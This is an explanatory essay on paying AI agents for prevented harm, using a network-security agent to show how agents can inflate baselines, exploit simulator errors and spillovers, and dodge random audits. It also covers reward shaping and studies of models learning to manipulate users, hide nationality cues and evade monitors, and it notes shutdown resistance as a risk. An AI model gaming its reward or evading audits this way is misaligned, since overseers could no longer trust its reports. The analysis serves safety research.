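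In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path and the agent would have to push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes them. Farquhar and colleagues' agent evaluates its plan as if the person would still be on the path afterwards, so it gains nothing by pushing and goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it can respond to the change but has no reason to cause it.

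For a prevention payment, the protected part would be whatever determines the baseline. An agent deciding whether to put a vase on the belt would calculate its later payments as if the vase were still on the table, so it would expect nothing for rescuing it. The value the designer substitutes must not depend on anything the action affects, or the agent will again have an incentive to endanger the vase.

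Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to choose that value:

- Freeze it at its present level. This is cheap, but the value goes out of date, as an electricity baseline measured in spring may by August.
- Use a rule for how it normally changes. The designer then needs to know the rule, and events outside the agent's control can still make it wrong.
- Simulate what would happen if a trusted policy were in charge. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good model of the whole system and a default policy that is safe, which doing nothing is not for a car.

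Except for effects within a single step, no experiment can measure the quantity the agent is supposed to maximize. After pushing the person into the river, an experimenter can't observe how the agent would have fared with the person still on the path. The designer has to simulate that outcome or make further assumptions. Chance makes the simulation harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a visitor who knocks over a vase one time in ten, and argue that the right comparison is with what this visitor was going to do, not with an average of one-tenth of a broken vase. A simulator can replay the same random events with and without the agent, but it is unclear how to do that outside a simulator.

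The agent also gives up some reward, earning 1 point in the ice-cream example when it could have earned 10. The designer intends this when the extra 9 points come from pushing someone into a river. But if the designer protects too much of the world, the agent will also ignore useful things it could achieve through the protected part.

An agent can still influence its baseline even when it has no incentive to do so. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method on a simulated recommendation system in which people grow to like whatever they see. Tastes shifted more slowly than under an ordinary system, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent more training time. But they still shifted, and did so somewhat even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the protected part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not intended to change it are unlikely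 to do harm. A baseline may not be stable in this sense. A factory's average electricity use, for example, rises whenever the factory has more orders.

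## How could an AI agent be rewarded for prevention without being paid to create danger?

An AI agent that protects a computer network could exploit its baseline much as the Rumford paper mill did. Suppose a company's network has 10 security incidents a month, such as stolen passwords and infected laptops. The company puts an agent in charge of security, measures a baseline for a month, and then gives it a point for each incident below that baseline. The points could be a reward in training or a fee for the firm that supplies the agent. The agent lets incidents rise to 16 in the baseline month and cuts them to 8 in the next. It earns 8 points, although the second month had only 2 fewer incidents than usual and the baseline month had 6 more.

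The company could instead fix the baseline at 10, the level before the agent arrived, and award 2 points for the second month. Or it could compare each month with the previous one, awarding a point for each incident fewer and deducting a point for each incident more. The agent would then lose 6 points in the first month and gain 8 in the second, for a total of 2.

Both answers are right only if incidents would have stayed at 10 without the agent. If new malware would have pushed them to 14 in the second month, the agent prevented 6 incidents but still earns only 2 points. If a supplier's software update would have cut incidents to 5 anyway, the agent made things worse and still earns 2.

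| Second-month incidents without the agent | Actually avoided | Own history pays | Fixed baseline pays | Change pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | −3 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

A fixed baseline is hard to game because events after the start can't change it, but for the same reason it doesn't account for the new malware. To credit the agent with 6 avoided incidents, the company has to estimate that 14 would have happened without it. The agent may be able to influence any estimate that uses current information.

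### What paying for change can do

Payment for change works only if the agent loses as many points for an increase as it gains for an equal decrease. If the company ignored increases, the agent could let incidents climb to 16 and bring them back to 8 every two months, earning 8 points each time. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), describes a similar problem with a simulated bicycle in 1998. Its designers rewarded it for driving towards a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

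Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when a designer can add a bonus without changing which behaviour is best. Designers add such bonuses, a practice called reward shaping, to help an agent learn faster. The safe kind gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the difference:

bonus for moving from s to s′ = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

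Here γ is the discount factor, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. The theorem is that a policy is optimal with this bonus if and only if it is optimal without it. The designer can choose any potential, but if there is no discounting, the potential must be zero in the state where the task ends. Any other form of bonus can make the wrong policy optimal in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment in advance. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result to all changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies.

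The proof works because adding the bonus lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

Payment for change is a bonus of this kind, with no discounting and a potential equal to minus the number of incidents that month. But the theorem only guarantees that the policies that were best under the original reward stay best. If the company pays only for change, the original reward is always zero, so every policy is equally good. Under the theorem's conditions, they remain equally good with the bonus, and the agent has no reason to prevent anything.

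The agent in the example earned 2 points for getting down to 8 incidents only because the bonuses stopped there. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that over a finite run without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting one, which here is −8 − (−10) = 2. Since the agent influences the final potential, the bonus can change which policy is best. In one of Grześ's examples, it leads an agent to choose an ending worth 0 over one worth 100.

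Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero when the run ends. In the network example, this adds a closing payment of 8 points and brings the total to 10. An agent that left incidents at 16 would also get 10, because it would lose 6 points and then receive 16 at the close. So payment for change gives no incentive if the closing payment is included, and rewards only a low count in the final month if it is left out. Without the closing payment, the agent could neglect the network all year and disconnect half of it in December.

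A developer who only wants to train the agent to prevent incidents doesn't need a baseline and can simply deduct a point for every incident. The agent then loses 24 points over the two months if it lets incidents rise to 16 and then cuts them to 8, 20 if it leaves them at 10, and 16 if it holds them at 8. Unlike most buyers of carbon credits, a developer can impose this penalty, because the agent can't decline to enrol. The agent might still hide incidents or disconnect useful machines, but a better baseline wouldn't prevent that either.

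The company does need a counterfactual to measure how many incidents the agent prevented, for example when paying its supplier or choosing between two agents. An agent that has 8 incidents where there would have been 14 has prevented more than one that has 6 where there would have been 7.

### A network without the agent

Suppose the company has two similar networks and keeps the old security software on one of them. If that network has 14 incidents and the agent's network has 8, the agent correctly earns 6 points. But a single comparison is unreliable. If incidents occur independently, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 4.7, so a result of 2 or 10 would not be surprising. Averaging twelve such pairs of networks reduces the standard deviation to about 1.4.

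The agent can influence the comparison through spillover effects on the control network. If attackers who fail against the agent's network move to the control network and cause 2 more incidents there, the agent earns 8 points instead of 6. It also gains by keeping quiet about a security flaw that both networks share.

Helpful spillovers lower the agent's reward. If the agent gets a criminal group's server shut down, incidents on the control network might fall from 14 to 11. The agent has then prevented 9 incidents across the two networks but earns only 3 points.

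Using two agents' networks as controls for each other would give each agent a reason to make the other look bad. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns more generally that agents that appear safe when tested separately may produce unsafe results when their decisions interact.

### A forecast from a separate model

The company could have another model forecast its incidents from attacks reported across the industry. If that model accounts for the new malware and forecasts 14 incidents, the agent earns 6 points, and the company doesn't have to leave a network less protected.

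The forecast would probably be more accurate if it also used data from the company's own network, but the agent produces much of that data. Suppose each extra incident this month raises the forecast by a quarter of an incident in each of the next six months. The agent would lose 1 point by letting one attack through and gain 1.5 points from the higher forecasts. False alarms might also raise the forecast, and the agent would lose no points for them.

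*The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026) models a similar problem, in which a regulator infers a person's type and chooses an incentive to match. The person can imitate another type to get a better offer, but loses something by acting out of character. The company could make manipulation harder for the agent by counting only incidents that company staff have confirmed. This would stop false alarms but not real incidents that the agent deliberately allowed. Leaving out the company's data altogether would stop both, but would make the forecast less accurate.

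### A simulated month

The company could also simulate the same month without the agent, but it would first have to decide what takes the agent's place. With no security at all, the simulated network might have 60 incidents, and the agent would earn 52 points, mostly for work the old software already did. Krakovna and colleagues compare their agent with a simulated reference agent that follows a default policy, which the designer must choose. Their proof that this comparison removes the incentive to interfere covers only environments without chance events.

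*WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robot control, describes a way to compare actual events with those that would have followed under a different policy, while keeping chance the same. A simulator infers the random events behind what actually happened and reuses them under the other policy. The method relies on a correct causal simulator.

Some simulator errors cancel if the company simulates the month both with and without the agent. Suppose the simulator always predicts 3 incidents too many, and it predicts 17 without the agent. Subtracting the 8 incidents that actually happened would award the agent 9 points, but subtracting the 11 that the simulator predicts with the agent gives the correct 6.

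Errors that depend on what the agent does don't cancel. Suppose the simulator predicts that updating the office printers would prevent 5 incidents and that resetting weak passwords would prevent 3. The password prediction is correct, but updating the printers would really prevent only 1. An agent with time for only one job earns more by updating the printers. It can exploit the error just by choosing that job, without tampering with the simulator.

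Deterrence causes another error, because attackers who see strong defences and give up may leave no trace in the records. A simulator that replays only recorded attacks might therefore show 11 incidents without the agent instead of 14. The agent would receive more reward if it let attackers begin and stopped them late, because each attempt would then be recorded.

### Where the comparison with human programs breaks down

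The electricity and carbon cases are a good guide to how these payments fail, but they are less reliable for choosing remedies, partly because a developer can copy and rerun software.

Rerunning the original program can expose a false speedup score, but only if the conditions match. In AutoTuneBench, Chen found that the same settings change improved performance by 17 percent on one machine and by only 0.5 percent on another of the same model. A security company can restore a network from a backup and infect it with the same malware, but it can't reproduce the attackers' behavior.

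It can also experiment on the agent. For example, it could place copies of the agent in 100 test networks and tell half of the copies that this month will set their baseline. If those copies' networks have more incidents than the others, the agent is probably inflating its baseline. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a law article, notes that researchers can run experiments on AI agents that would be impossible on humans. Such a test is much less useful if the agent can tell a test network from a real one.

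Fines and prison are harder to apply to AI agents because, as *Governing AI Agents* points out, agents do not by default value money or freedom. Training an agent to value its own money would give it interests that compete with its owner's, and training it to value its freedom could give it a reason to resist being shut down. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) lists other possible sanctions, such as disabling an agent, confiscating its assets or modifying it, but considers them difficult to design. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) objects that punishing a whole model would also punish "innocent" instances of it.

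*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that a penalty can work on an agent that feels no fear if the agent pursues goals and needs assets to achieve them, because confiscating the assets makes those goals harder to reach. This may be true of an agent that owns assets and understands the rules, but the security agent owns nothing. Its developer can instead retrain every copy, which is closer to a repair than a punishment. The objection about innocent instances is weaker for retraining, because copies of the same model would probably act alike in the same situation. Fines can still deter the firm that supplies the agent, if the firm has enough money to pay them.

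An agent may also act faster and in more places than auditors can check. Suppose copies of it protect 5,000 networks and auditors inspect 50 at random each month. If the agent inflates the baseline on five networks, the auditors have about a 5 percent chance of inspecting at least one of them in a given month. If it inflates the baseline on 100, the chance rises to about 63 percent, and finding one case would give the auditors good reason to suspect every copy.

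Software can also record everything an agent does, and other AI systems can read records that are too long for people to review. But *Governing AI Agents* warns that AI monitors are subject to the same risks as the agents they watch.

### How training can bring the incentive back

An agent may learn to inflate its baseline without anyone intending it. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that improve their scores by changing the data they will face later. For example, a news site might score a recommender on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The recommender can raise its score by learning what readers like or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

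A natural precaution is to reward each action only for its immediate result, so that the agent gains nothing by preparing for later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with an agent that repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point immediately and raised it by a full point in the next round. An agent that learns only from the current round should refuse to cooperate, and this one did refuse when trained with a standard method.

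The researchers then trained many agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large groups of agents often learned to cooperate, because those that had prepared for the next round tended to score better. A security company could make the same mistake if it trained its agent only on the current month's incidents but kept whichever version earned the most over the year. That selection would favour versions that let incidents rise while the company was measuring the baseline.

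Krueger and colleagues tried moving the agents between copies of the environment, so that an agent's preparations benefited the next agent to arrive there. This brought cooperation close to its normal level in most set-ups, though cooperation could still reach 20 percent with only ten agents. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender. It also relies on the copies not influencing one another, so spillover between networks could undermine it. And if the company scored its agents as a group, each could still gain by raising the baseline for the next.

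Later work has found related problems when an agent can influence the people who judge it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly. An auditor who checked 50 users at random would have a 36 percent chance of including none of the users open to manipulation.

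*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight objectives for systems that can change what people want. Each may allow unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be practical. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, in total and at each step. This limit also needs a baseline, because people's preferences change for other reasons too.

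### Rewarding approved procedures

The company could reward the agent for steps that a human overseer approves, such as installing security updates promptly or checking unusual logins, instead of for avoided incidents. An overseer who understood what was happening would not approve of letting attackers in. But the company would have to avoid rewarding the agent for each infection it removes, because the agent could then allow infections just to remove them.

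Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that blocks this route. The overseer scores each action partly on how useful it is likely to be later, but training doesn't pass later rewards back to earlier actions. If an agent lets in an infection today and is rewarded for removing it tomorrow, that reward doesn't reinforce letting it in.

In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. When trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, much as a developer might choose a generous baseline. When trained with MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, more thorough set. The experiment had only two steps, so it is limited evidence about an agent that works for months. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced MONA's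 advantage over ordinary training in a simple simulated world, where an agent could block a camera to collect its reward twice.

The method fails if approval depends on what happens after the action. In another experiment, a model had to rewrite loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers had made nationality a perfect predictor of the right decision. When they based approval of the rewriting on the decisions that a second, unchanging model then made, the first model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. A security company that based its approval on simulated incident counts could create a similar loophole.

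Rewarding approved steps reduces performance. The researchers' example is "Move 37", which the AlphaGo program played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer might similarly reject a network change that looks odd but would have stopped a new kind of attack. In January 2025 the researchers thought MONA was probably unnecessary for the AI systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first. They also warned that training a capable agent against a monitor could teach it to avoid detection.

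Approval doesn't eliminate gaming either, because the agent can still make a single action look better than it is. The company also loses the direct link between reward and results, so an agent could be rewarded for following every approved procedure even if incidents doubled because the procedures were out of date.

To guard against that, the company could compare incidents with those on control networks once a year and use the results to revise the procedures, but not to calculate the agent's reward. If it also used the results to decide which version of the agent to keep, however, it could bring back the incentive that Krueger and colleagues found.
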